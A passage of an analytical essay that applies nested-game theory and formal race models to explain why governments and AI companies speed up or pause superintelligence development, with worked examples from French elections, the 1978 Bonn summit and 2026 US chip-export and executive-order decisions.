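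The election that December left the parties' positions unchanged apart from losses for the Volksunie, a Flemish regionalist party, according to Deweerdt (1980), in *Overzicht van het Belgisch politiek gebeuren in 1979*. The Volksunie's chairman had signed the pact, so its voters had particular reason to feel betrayed. Its losses are some evidence that the second arena was real, at least for that party.

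The Belgian model predicts that leaders will compromise more readily when their followers can't watch them, which is a more useful prediction than the British model makes. But a single pact, whose failure Tsebelis already knew about, can't test it. A test would require comparing many negotiations, some secret and some public, on issues of similar importance.

### French allies between two rounds

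The French case is much closer to a real test. France elects its National Assembly in single-member constituencies, usually over two rounds. In 1978, the Communists and Socialists on the left faced the Gaullists and the supporters of President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing on the right. Within each coalition, the party that came second in the first round was supposed to transfer its votes to its ally for the second. The parties did this well in some constituencies and badly in others, and a failure sometimes gave the seat to the other side.

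The national stakes were high. For a year, commentators and pollsters had predicted a dramatic change, and many expected the left to win. The New Republic's *No New Bedfellows* reports that the governing parties instead kept their majority, with 290 seats to the left's 201.

Tsebelis tested his theory against rival theories. Spatial models place parties on a line from left to right and assume that voters choose the nearest candidate. They imply that Communist voters will reliably support a Socialist in the second round, because the alternative is further to the right. Socialist voters should be less reliable in supporting a Communist, because some of them may be nearer to the right than to the Communists. Vote transfers should also work better within the right, where the two parties are closer together.

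Tsebelis expected all four parties to respond to the same two local conditions. One is the relative strength of the left and right coalitions. In a close race, a party's votes are more likely to decide the seat, so helping its ally is worth more. The other is the relative strength of the allies. If they are almost equal, the weaker one may hope to overtake its partner at the next election, and a victory for the partner now would make that harder. These conditions change the payoffs in the game between the allies, as the funding arena did for the two AI developers.

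Tsebelis tested this by regression, a method that estimates how much an outcome changes with each of several factors. The outcome was how well a coalition held together between the rounds, and the main predictors were the relative strength of the coalitions and of the partners within each. The 1988 article, *Nested Games*, also mentions a dummy variable, coded 0 or 1, for the opponent's identity. He used a linear equation as a first approximation and acknowledged that a curve might fit better. He left out the overseas constituencies.

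All the parties behaved as the theory predicted. This is stronger evidence than the British or Belgian case provides, because the first round had fixed the predictors before anyone transferred a vote, and the sample contained successful transfers as well as failures. The results could also have favored the spatial models, if the Socialists had refused to help Communists regardless of the local balance.

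The data have an important weakness. They are totals for each constituency, so they don't show what individual voters did. If a Socialist gets 8,000 votes in the first round, a Communist gets 5,000, and the Socialist gets 13,000 in the second, every Communist voter may have switched to the Socialist. Or perhaps 4,000 switched, 1,000 stayed at home, and 1,000 people who had abstained in the first round voted for the Socialist. Tsebelis says that nothing can correct for this in aggregate data, but he thinks the problem was small because the election was so polarised.

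He is also not worried that the regression's errors may be correlated. He thinks this makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, so any significant result is all the more convincing. That is reasonable if the correlation is between separate equations for the different parties. But if neighbouring constituencies had similar errors, perhaps because of a regional quarrel between the allies, the usual calculation could overstate how precise the results are.

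Tsebelis also found that parties behaved differently depending on whether the electorate could see the game between the allies. Voters who want their coalition to win can punish a party for abandoning its ally only if they notice, so the party risks more when the game is visible. Secrecy played a similar role in Belgium.

### What other studies of French elections add

Some of the pattern was known before Tsebelis. In February 1978, a month before the election, *Electoral Rules in Elections by Absolute Majority* (Bon and Jaffré, 1978) listed five factors that affected whether a left-wing candidate won a second-round duel. They included the left's strength in the first round, the balance of power within the left, and the candidate's party, since a Communist did not mobilise the left's voters in the same way as a non-Communist. Tsebelis derived the effect of the local balance from the parties'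 incentives and showed that it applied on the right as well as the left.

It is also unclear whether parties control the transfers, since voters cast the votes. The Nation's *How the Left Is Helping to Re-elect Giscard* reports that in a series of by-elections shortly before the 1981 presidential election, when the Communists and Socialists had fallen out, most Communist voters supported the left's candidate in the second round whatever the party line was. If that was also true in 1978, a poor transfer may reflect the voters' own choices more than a decision by their leaders. Alexopoulos (2005), in a review of the Greek edition of the book, notes that Tsebelis does not explain how the preferences of individuals turn into the strategy of a group. This gap matters most in France, where the supposed player consists of thousands of individual voters.

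Willis and Indridason suggest one way parties can still affect the result. Allies compete with each other in the first round, and each is tempted to campaign against the other. But these attacks may leave the loser's supporters unwilling to vote for the winner a week later. On this account, leaders influence whether votes transfer between allies by how they campaign before the first round, even if they can't direct their voters afterwards. Willis and Indridason derive new hypotheses about when parties will avoid attacking their allies, and because they study many elections, their conclusions don't depend on the peculiarities of one.

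Granzier-Nakajima, Pons and Tricaud (2021), in *The Large Effects of a Small Win*, study a related decision by candidates, whether to stay in the race for the second round. They compare candidates who barely came first with candidates who barely came second. The two groups should be alike in most other respects, so any later difference is probably due to the ranking itself. Those who narrowly came first were more likely to stay in and to win. The effects were larger for coming second instead of third, and largest when the candidates had the same political orientation.

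In another version of the study, *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects*, Granzier, Pons and Tricaud (2019) give three explanations for the effects: allied parties agree on which candidate should drop out, voters coordinate on the same candidate, and some people like to vote for a winner. The agreements support Tsebelis's view that parties act strategically between the rounds, but they also occur when the allies are almost level, when he would expect the most rivalry. Near-equal allies may still cooperate less often than unequal ones, so this doesn't refute him, but it suggests that a simple rule about who goes through can settle many of the disputes his theory predicts.

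Some voters may not be thinking about the result. Pons and Tricaud (2017), in *Expressive Voting and Its Cost*, use French runoffs with two or three candidates to study people who vote to express a preference, even when this leads to a worse outcome. A Socialist who stays at home because she can't bear to vote for a Communist isn't giving up the seat to gain something in another arena. Voters like her would produce poor transfers even if both parties' leaders wanted the alliance to succeed. If bitterness between the allies' supporters is greatest where the two parties are evenly matched, Tsebelis's regression would still predict where transfers fail, but his explanation of the failures would be wrong.

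## The view that racing is rational within the race itself

The most familiar defence of racing is that if we don't build superintelligence, our rivals will, an argument that depends only on the race itself. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives this as the usual answer to why anyone is still building superintelligence, and disputes it. Roussel and colleagues cite a think-tank version. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The American Enterprise Institute replied that Alibaba had a roadmap to superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion, so an American pause would mainly help China. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the Trump administration already cites the danger of losing ground when it opposes regulation,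 and officials might one day accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind was unacceptable.

If this argument is right, an actor who cares only about the race and its dangers will still cut safety, so we don't need elections or funding markets to explain moves in the race. Several mathematical models show when that is true.

### Cutting safety to finish first

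The first was by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

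A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The enmity between the teams, *e*, is at most 1, so no team prefers a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

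*s* = μ / (*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With four teams, the chance is 75%. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. As in a prisoner's dilemma, the two hostile teams would both do better if they agreed to choose full safety, because each would then expect a payoff of 0.5 instead of the 0.25 it expects from the race.

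More information can increase the risk. If the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, before they choose their safety levels, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1.

Every team in this model makes the correct choice, and none of them has voters or investors to please. The result depends heavily on μ, which measures how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. At μ = 2, two hostile teams that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's take no risks.

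### When restraint doesn't reduce the danger

Abraham and colleagues model two countries racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country develops AGI at a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of being first drops from a half to *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe.

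Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating is worthwhile if

(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that A = 10, B = 2 and *x* = 0.25, so the left-hand side is 2. If *c* is 1, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, they are T = 5, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 1, which is an assurance game. A greater danger therefore makes mutual restraint possible, but it gives a country no reason to hold back against a rival that is already accelerating. Both countries then incur *c* whatever the country does, and it gains 2 by accelerating too, however large *c* is.

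Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole theory on this cancellation. Suppose that AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. It stays under control with probability π, costs I to deploy, and does D worth of damage to each side if it goes wrong. Then the payoffs are:

Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: −(1 − π)D

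Deploying first is worth πV − I more than coming second, whatever the size of D. If V is 100, π is 50%, I is 10 and D is 1,000, deploying first is worth −460 and coming second is worth −500. If D is a million, deploying first is still better by 40. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

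Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Each company also puts a larger share of its resources into speed when it has more competitors.

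These results offer a simple explanation for why some leaders warn of catastrophe and speed up anyway. These leaders can be sincere about the danger and still believe that their own restraint would not reduce it.

But Tan's comparison omits the outcome in which nobody deploys. Both sides would then get 0, which is far better than −460. D cancels out of the comparison only if someone is certain to deploy and the risk is the same whoever does. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, and that once it is under way, each side must take the other's acceleration as given. That may be true of some races, but it is an assumption about the rival. If each side deploys only because it expects the other to, they are in an assurance game without trust, and the size of the catastrophe gives them a strong reason to build it.

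The cancellation also fails if a player thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, because a larger D then makes racing more attractive. If a player has a 60% chance of keeping its own AI under control and the rival has a 50% chance, the player gains an extra 0.1 × D by going first, or 100 if D is 1,000. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. This reasoning is probably the best single-arena explanation of why a safety-minded company races, but it can't be sound for everyone, since two rivals can't both be the safer one.

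### How bad a catastrophe must be before a state pauses

Roussel and colleagues drop the assumption that one side's restraint makes no difference. Their model has five variables.

| Variable | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap, Δ | The front-runner's lead, in computing power, research progress and GDP | 0 upwards |
| Winner's advantage, W | How much better it is to win than to lose safely | 0 to 1 |
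| Cost of losing control, C | The harm to each state from an uncontrolled superintelligence, when a safe win is worth 1 | 0 upwards |
| Uncertainty, σ | Doubt about whether, and with what capability, anyone can build superintelligence | Above 0 |
| Safety level, *s* | The chance that the winner keeps control | 1 for a state that pauses, 0.85 for one that races |

A state gets 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −C for a catastrophe. The 15% risk from racing is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe on this scale.

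A pause in this model is temporary, so a state that pauses can still win. If both states make the same move, the front-runner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the other state pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − *s*) / σ.

Now take equal rivals (Δ = 0) in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.2. B is 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75, so racing multiplies the odds by about 2.1. If one state races and the other pauses, the racer wins 68% of the time and the pauser 32%. The payoffs are:

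T = 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

R = 0.5

P = 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C

S = 0.32 − 0.68 × 0.15C

Once C is above about 0.76, R exceeds T, so each state will pause if the other does. S exceeds P only once C is above about 2.16, and each state will then pause even if the other races.

| C | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | Prisoner's dilemma: both race |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.22 | Assurance game: both pause, or both race |
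| 3 | 0.27 | 0.5 | −0.03 | 0.02 | Both pause |

Because a safe loss is worth 0 here, C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat. A state will race whatever its rival does if it considers a catastrophe worse than defeat by only half the gap between defeat and victory. In Abraham and colleagues' model, no catastrophe is bad enough to make a country hold back alone, but here a C of 2.16 is enough, because a state that pauses still has a 32% chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe.

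Roussel and colleagues call the three results in the table Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. The fourth result, Subversion, requires unequal rivals. A front-runner with a lead of 0.2 would win 73% of the time when both make the same move. For any C between about 0.70 and 1.57, the front-runner pauses whatever the laggard does, while the laggard races because that is its only good chance of catching up. Above 1.57, both pause. So within the race itself, the laggard has the stronger reason to be reckless.

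The thresholds are very sensitive to σ. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so that a given gain in speed has more effect on who wins, the threshold for pausing together rises from 0.76 to 1.59 and the one for pausing alone from 2.16 to 8.86. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both thresholds, to 0.23 and 1.22 if σ stays at 0.2 and W falls from 1 to 0.7.

Lowering the risk of racing from 15% to 5% changes the thresholds surprisingly little, to 1.21 and 1.70. The model ties speed to danger, so a state that takes a third of the risk gets only a third of the boost, B. Someone who thinks a small cut in safety gives a big lead would find racing far easier to justify than it is in this model.

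Roussel and colleagues use the model to argue against the view that states are bound to race. They think the value governments assign to C has been rising since 2023, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park and the new AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence about thresholds, because a government can sign a declaration or open an institute without much weakening its position in the race, whether its C is 0.5 or 3.

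### Companies that can change speed

The models so far treat the race as one decision, apart from Tan's, which concerns the moment of deployment. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies adjust their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a company at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays behind the safety threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Lost profit is the only harm the companies consider.

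A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. If both keep pace with safety instead of racing, each gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). A company that keeps pace while its rival races gives up (1 − *g*)α. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the companies race when the risk is below the first quantity, and may either race or keep pace when it is between the two. When the risk is above the second, keeping pace is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't.

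For example, if α is 20% a year, β is 10% and *g* is one half, the cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year. Two companies facing a 4% annual risk of total ruin would race, and by their own standards they would be right to. At 7%, they would be in something like an assurance game.

Secrecy makes restraint harder here too, because a company can build a hidden lead before it deploys a model and its rival responds. If the companies in the example discount future profits at 15% a year and the annual risk is 7%, they can sustain restraint as long as hidden progress comes to light within about 4.7 years. If the risk is 5.5%, it has to come to light within about one year. An earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a company that stops can't restart. In its model, when the risk is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop only if the other does. If they can't monitor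 each other well, they fall into a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope the other will give up first.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes shared existential risks. So most of these models support a narrower claim than "if we don't build it, they will", which is that racing is rational when the players think the danger is modest compared with the prize, or are confident that the rival won't stop and that stopping alone would achieve little.

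### What counts as reckless on this view

If the rival is going to race anyway, an observer can call a race move self-defeating only by treating catastrophe as worse than the actor does, or winning as less valuable. Suppose that, in the example with equal rivals, a government rates the badness of catastrophe at C = 0.5 and a critic rates it at C = 3. The government should race, while the critic would pause even if the rival did not. They could agree about every fact, including the 15% risk, and neither would have made an error of reasoning. The move would still be unsafe for everybody else, but that is a different objection from calling it self-defeating.

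Between the thresholds, they could also disagree about how likely the rival is to pause. At C = 1, a state should pause only if it is at least 70% sure that the other will. A critic who is 80% sure and a minister who is 60% sure will recommend opposite policies even if they have the same values. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race make it self-defeating. If they are right, the minister is mistaken.

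The view has trouble explaining actors who race while saying that AI could cause human extinction. In the example, the state should pause alone if it considers extinction more than 2.16 times as bad as losing to a rival, and it is hard to see how a government that values its citizens' lives could put the ratio any lower. Defenders of the view can reply that the actor may think the risk is much lower than 15%, that its own restraint wouldn't reduce the risk, or that it is safer than its rivals. Each reply is plausible for some actors, but an analyst who chooses among them after seeing the move can make any race look rational, as can an analyst who is free to choose the outside weight *w*.

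### One mind for each player

These models treat a state or a company as a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that states, firms and researchers run several overlapping races with different incentives, but their model has two countries, each directing its companies. This simplification is reasonable if the people making the decisions face the losses from racing and the gains from winning in roughly the same proportions as the country does. That may not be true of a minister who expects to leave office in two years, or a chief executive who needs money by the spring.

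The assumption also implies that race moves should follow changes in the race, such as a rival's advance, a narrower lead, a new competitor or new evidence about the danger. They shouldn't cluster before elections or funding rounds unless something in the race changed at the same time. If a government weakened its safety rules a month before an election, when no rival had moved and nobody had learned anything new about the risk, these models could explain why the government might want weaker rules but not why it acted that month.

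A model's payoffs can include rewards from other arenas without anyone noticing. In a repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues add the returns that each country earns from its progress before AGI arrives. With the numbers used earlier, *c* = 1 and a 90% chance that any given round passes without AGI, two countries that each commit to one pace can sustain restraint if it earns at least 0.11 more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn at least 1 more per round. For a company, those returns would come from customers and investors, so a model that includes them already includes a funding market. The single-arena view is a distinct explanation only if the rewards for racing come from beating the rival.

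Roussel and colleagues list "nested games" among the things their model leaves out, although they don't cite Tsebelis. They note that the actors inside each nation play countless games with one another. Their example is the United States, where the ruling party is trying to keep power through a four-year presidential cycle. Short-term decisions therefore matter to the party, and they may contradict what would be rational for the nation in the long term.

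## The view that domestic politics explains what governments do

Domestic politics can keep a country racing in two ways. A leader who wants to agree on restraint with a rival may be unable to get the agreement accepted at home. A leader who expects to lose office may take a gamble that is bad for the country but could keep the leader in power. Political scientists developed both explanations long before the AI race, to account for economic summits and wars.

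### Agreements that have to pass at home

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, describes a national leader as playing a "two-level game" at two tables. Foreign leaders sit at the first table, and the leader's own party, legislators, government agencies and interest groups sit at the second. A move that makes sense at one table may be a blunder at the other, but the leader has to make the same move at both.

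Robert Putnam divides international bargaining into negotiation and ratification. Ratification can be a formal vote, such as the two-thirds majority the US Senate needs to approve a treaty, or any informal consent that a deal depends on. If trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity plan their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund, ratification has failed. Undemocratic countries have ratification too. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty.

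A country's win-set is the set of international agreements that would pass at home in a yes-or-no vote. Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose they want to cap the computing power used to train AI at 100 units and divide it between them. Country X's legislature will accept any share of at least 40, and country Y's any share of at least 30, so X can get anything from 40 to 70. If Y starts requiring a larger majority and its minimum rises to 50, X can get at most 50. The stricter rule helps Y by limiting what it can concede. But if Y's minimum rises to 65, no division can pass in both countries, and the race continues.

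Negotiators know that a small win-set can be an advantage. During the talks on the Panama Canal, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators had to accept the treaty. But a small win-set also raises the risk that the talks will fail, or that a leader will sign an agreement and be unable to deliver it. Putnam calls the second problem involuntary defection, to distinguish it from the deliberate cheating of the prisoner's dilemma. The rival may struggle to tell the two apart, since a leader who never meant to keep a promise can blame the legislature.

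The size of the win-set depends partly on what people at home think will happen without a deal. Those who see little danger in a race expect to lose little if the talks collapse, so they will reject more agreements. Publicity can also shrink the win-set, as it did in Belgium, by drawing in groups that don't much mind if the talks fail.

### The Bonn summit of 1978

Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of the leading Western economies. The United States wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate growth, while the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, complained about how much oil America imported. At the summit, Schmidt agreed to a stimulus of 1% of national income, the Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Jimmy Carter pledged to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments carried out almost all of these commitments.

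Putnam found that each government contained a faction that already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but was too weak to get it. At the summit itself, each country seemed to be making a sacrifice in return for the others'. In West Germany, officials in the chancellor's office and the economics ministry favoured a stimulus, while the finance ministry, the smaller coalition party and the bankers opposed it. Schmidt pretended to be reluctant and, in Putnam's words, "let himself be pushed". American negotiators sometimes asked their foreign counterparts to press them harder on oil.

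The summit also made new bargains possible at home. Some people who opposed higher oil prices would accept them in return for jobs in export industries. Those jobs depended on faster growth abroad, which an international deal could produce but a domestic vote could not. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage, and it is a reason to expect that domestic politics will sometimes help rivals restrain each other.

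Elections affected the timing. In April 1979 Carter decided to free oil prices gradually, reaching world levels only by October 1981. His domestic advisers had wanted to put off the costly part until after the 1980 presidential election. Putnam is unsure whether Carter fully understood what his pledge would mean at home. If he didn't, the American part of the deal was partly a lucky mistake and does not meet Tsebelis's condition of adequate information.

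Putnam uses a numerical example to show that divisions at home can make a deal easier. In an AI version, a legislature considers two possible treaties, one that caps computing power and one that requires outside testing. Of its members, 45% would vote only for the caps, another 45% only for the testing, and the last 10% for either. Either treaty would pass with 55% of the vote. If 90% would vote only for the caps and the last 10% were unchanged, only the caps could pass. A rival therefore has more treaties to propose that a divided country would accept.

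Putnam cites Tsebelis's article on French coalitions as one of several models of linked games. In Tsebelis's theory, a second arena changes how much the actor gains from each option, while in Putnam's simplest version it determines which options are available. Most moves in the AI race don't require another government's agreement, so Putnam's model better explains why two governments fail to stop the race together than why one of them speeds up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a related paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2026) on technology companies as power brokers between the United States and China.

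### Gambling to stay in office

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, ask how citizens can control a leader who knows more than they do about a foreign conflict. Citizens can't tell whether a war was a good idea when it began, so they have to judge the leader by how it turns out, and they will sometimes remove one who made the best possible decision. Their threat to punish failure also perversely gives a leader a reason to continue a war that is going badly, because making peace means losing office and fighting on offers at least some chance of a recovery. Downs and Rocke call this gambling for resurrection.

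Here is an invented case. A rushed national AI programme has a 30% chance of succeeding, which would be worth 10 to the country, and a 70% chance of a failure that would cost it 10. The average result is −4. A cautious programme is worth 0, so the country should choose caution. Voters will re-elect the leader 90% of the time after a success and 5% of the time after a failure. The chance of re-election after rushing is therefore

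0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5% = 30.5%.

A leader with a 60% chance of re-election under the cautious programme will stick to it, but one with only a 20% chance will rush.

This assumes that the leader cares only about office. Rushing raises the weaker leader's chance of re-election by 10.5 percentage points and lowers the country's expected payoff by 4. If the leader also cares about the country, rushing is worthwhile only if another term is worth more than 4 / 0.105, or about 38, to the leader. That is nearly four times what a successful programme would be worth to the whole country. Politicians do value office highly, but this condition is much easier to meet when the damage to the country is small.

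*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) shows that leaders can have a motive to gamble even when everyone has the same information. In its model, a leader stays in power if more than half of a particular group backs them, and members are more likely to do so when a conflict goes well. Suppose the group has 200 members, and each backs the leader with a probability equal to the conflict's result, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the result is certain to be 0.4, the leader can expect only 80 votes and has less than a 1% chance of staying in power. A gamble with equal odds of 0.6 and 0.2 has the same average result but raises that chance to about 50%. A leader who is certain of 0.6 is almost safe, and a gamble of the same size would reduce their chances.

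Their historical case is Germany's decision to launch unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. They argue that by the end of 1916 Germany's political leaders were so desperate for a good enough peace that they chose this strategy knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war.

If the mechanism applies to AI, insecure leaders should take more risks than secure ones, and a leader with a failing programme may commit even more to it. But the mechanism depends on the leader's losses being limited. In most gambles, the worst a politician faces is losing office, and someone who expects that anyway has little to lose. A loss of control over a superintelligence could kill the leader along with everyone else. So the mechanism fits gambles that risk an embarrassing failure or a wasted budget better than those that risk extinction, unless the leader doesn't believe the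 disaster will happen or expects it to be decades away.

### Adding a domestic gain to the race model

The model by Roussel and colleagues has one threshold for pausing if the rival pauses and another for pausing even if the rival races. The following extension, which is not in their paper, shows how domestic politics would change both thresholds.

Suppose racing brings a leader a domestic gain of *d*, whatever the rival does, in units where a safe win in the race is worth 1. Both payoffs from racing, T and P, then rise by *d*. Let P^R be the chance of winning when racing against a pausing rival, and P^S the chance of winning when pausing against a racing one.

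If the rival pauses, a state that races adds P^R(1 − *s*) to the risk of catastrophe. The harm from this extra risk now has to outweigh *d* as well, so the cost of catastrophe, C, at which the state will pause rises by

*d* / [P^R(1 − *s*)].

If the rival races, there is some danger whatever the state does. Pausing removes the danger only when the pauser wins, which reduces the risk of catastrophe by P^S(1 − *s*). The second threshold therefore rises by

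*d* / [P^S(1 − *s*)].

In the example with equal rivals, P^R is 0.68, P^S is 0.32 and 1 − *s* is 0.15. With *d* = 0.1, the threshold for pausing together rises from 0.76 to 1.74, and the one for pausing alone from 2.16 to 4.24.

| C | No domestic gain | Both leaders gain 0.1 by racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | Both pause | Assurance game |
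| 5 | Both pause | Both pause |

A gain of 0.1 is only a tenth of the difference between winning the race safely and losing it safely. Close to a threshold, an even smaller gain is enough to change the game. At C = 1, R exceeds T by about 0.025, so any gain larger than that creates a prisoner's dilemma, and a gain above 0.225 creates a deadlock. The leader may also care less about the race than the country does, because the results will come after the leader has left office. A leader who gives the country's payoffs half weight acts as if *d* were twice as large.

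Domestic gains have more effect on a country that is behind. When the front-runner leads by 0.2, the laggard will join it in a pause once C reaches 1.57, but a domestic gain of 0.1 raises that threshold to 3.09. The increase is about twice what the same gain would add to the front-runner's threshold, because a laggard that races is less likely to win and so less likely to cause the catastrophe itself.

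The gain can be negative. If each leader loses 0.05 in support by racing, the thresholds fall to 0.27 and 1.13. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A government that isn't worried about AI may still pause because its voters are worried, and in that case *d* has changed and C has not.

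Like the outside weight *w*, *d* explains a decision only if there is separate evidence of its size.

### American chips for China

In 2025, the US government approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for AI data centres. The decision is a good test of the theory, even though it was not a race move, because a government that wanted to win the AI race appeared to be strengthening its main opponent.

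President Trump and Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang brokered the deal to sell H200 chips to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia would route the chips through the United States so the US government could collect a 25% tariff. The deal infuriated China hawks, who wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power. Huang defended the sales in an April 2026 interview, saying that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

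Officials at the Commerce Department, which licenses exports, seem to have hurried to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Yet AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports". Meanwhile the number of licensed Chinese buyers was growing, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026), which also mentions continued scrutiny in Washington and Beijing.

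Sales then picked up briefly. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the line that includes the H200, in its third quarter. On 17 November, a day after the government issued new export rules, the company said it was no longer shipping the chips. Huang was not serving as chief executive at the time.

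Public revenue could be the second arena, but if the tariff applied to all the third-quarter sales, it raised about $600 million, a tiny amount beside the federal budget. Another candidate is the president's relationship with a rich and powerful industry, which Huang's part in the deal makes more plausible. However, access to the president also lets an executive try to persuade him that a policy is right. The hawks' anger was a domestic loss for Trump, so to show that *d* was positive we would need to know what he gained in return.

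Huang argues that if Chinese developers depend on American chips, Chinese chipmakers lose customers and the United States keeps some control over its rival's supply. The hawks think this matters less than the computing power China gains. Both arguments are about the race itself and do not depend on a second arena, and it is hard to know who is right. China's decision to restrict imports of the same chips, discussed below, suggests that its officials took the danger of dependence seriously.

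The timing also gives the domestic explanation little support. The government announced the new rules thirteen days after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. If it had wanted to please voters who were hawkish on China, it would have done better to announce them before the elections.

### The executive order that Trump postponed

A decision in May 2026 was closer to a race move. On 21 May Trump postponed signing an executive order on advanced AI that would have created a voluntary system for companies to report new models before release. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead". Since the previous evening he had spoken with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, Elon Musk, the head of xAI, and David Sacks, an architect of the administration's AI policy. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's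 AI executive order* (2026) reports both the conversations and his explanation.

If domestic politics explains the decision, Trump gave up a modest safeguard to keep an important part of his coalition happy. But much of his political movement favours regulating AI, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). To predict which group would win, we would need to know how much Trump valued each group's support before he made the decision.

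The simpler reading is that he believed what he said. He gave much the same answer to calls for a slowdown in September, declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. This consistency is some evidence that he was sincere. But executives who want fewer rules will naturally talk to a president about China, so the same conversation could have changed his view of the race or reminded him who his political allies were.

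Trump issued a weaker order on 2 June. It cut the time for government review before a model's release to 30 days and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

### The order to withdraw Anthropic's models

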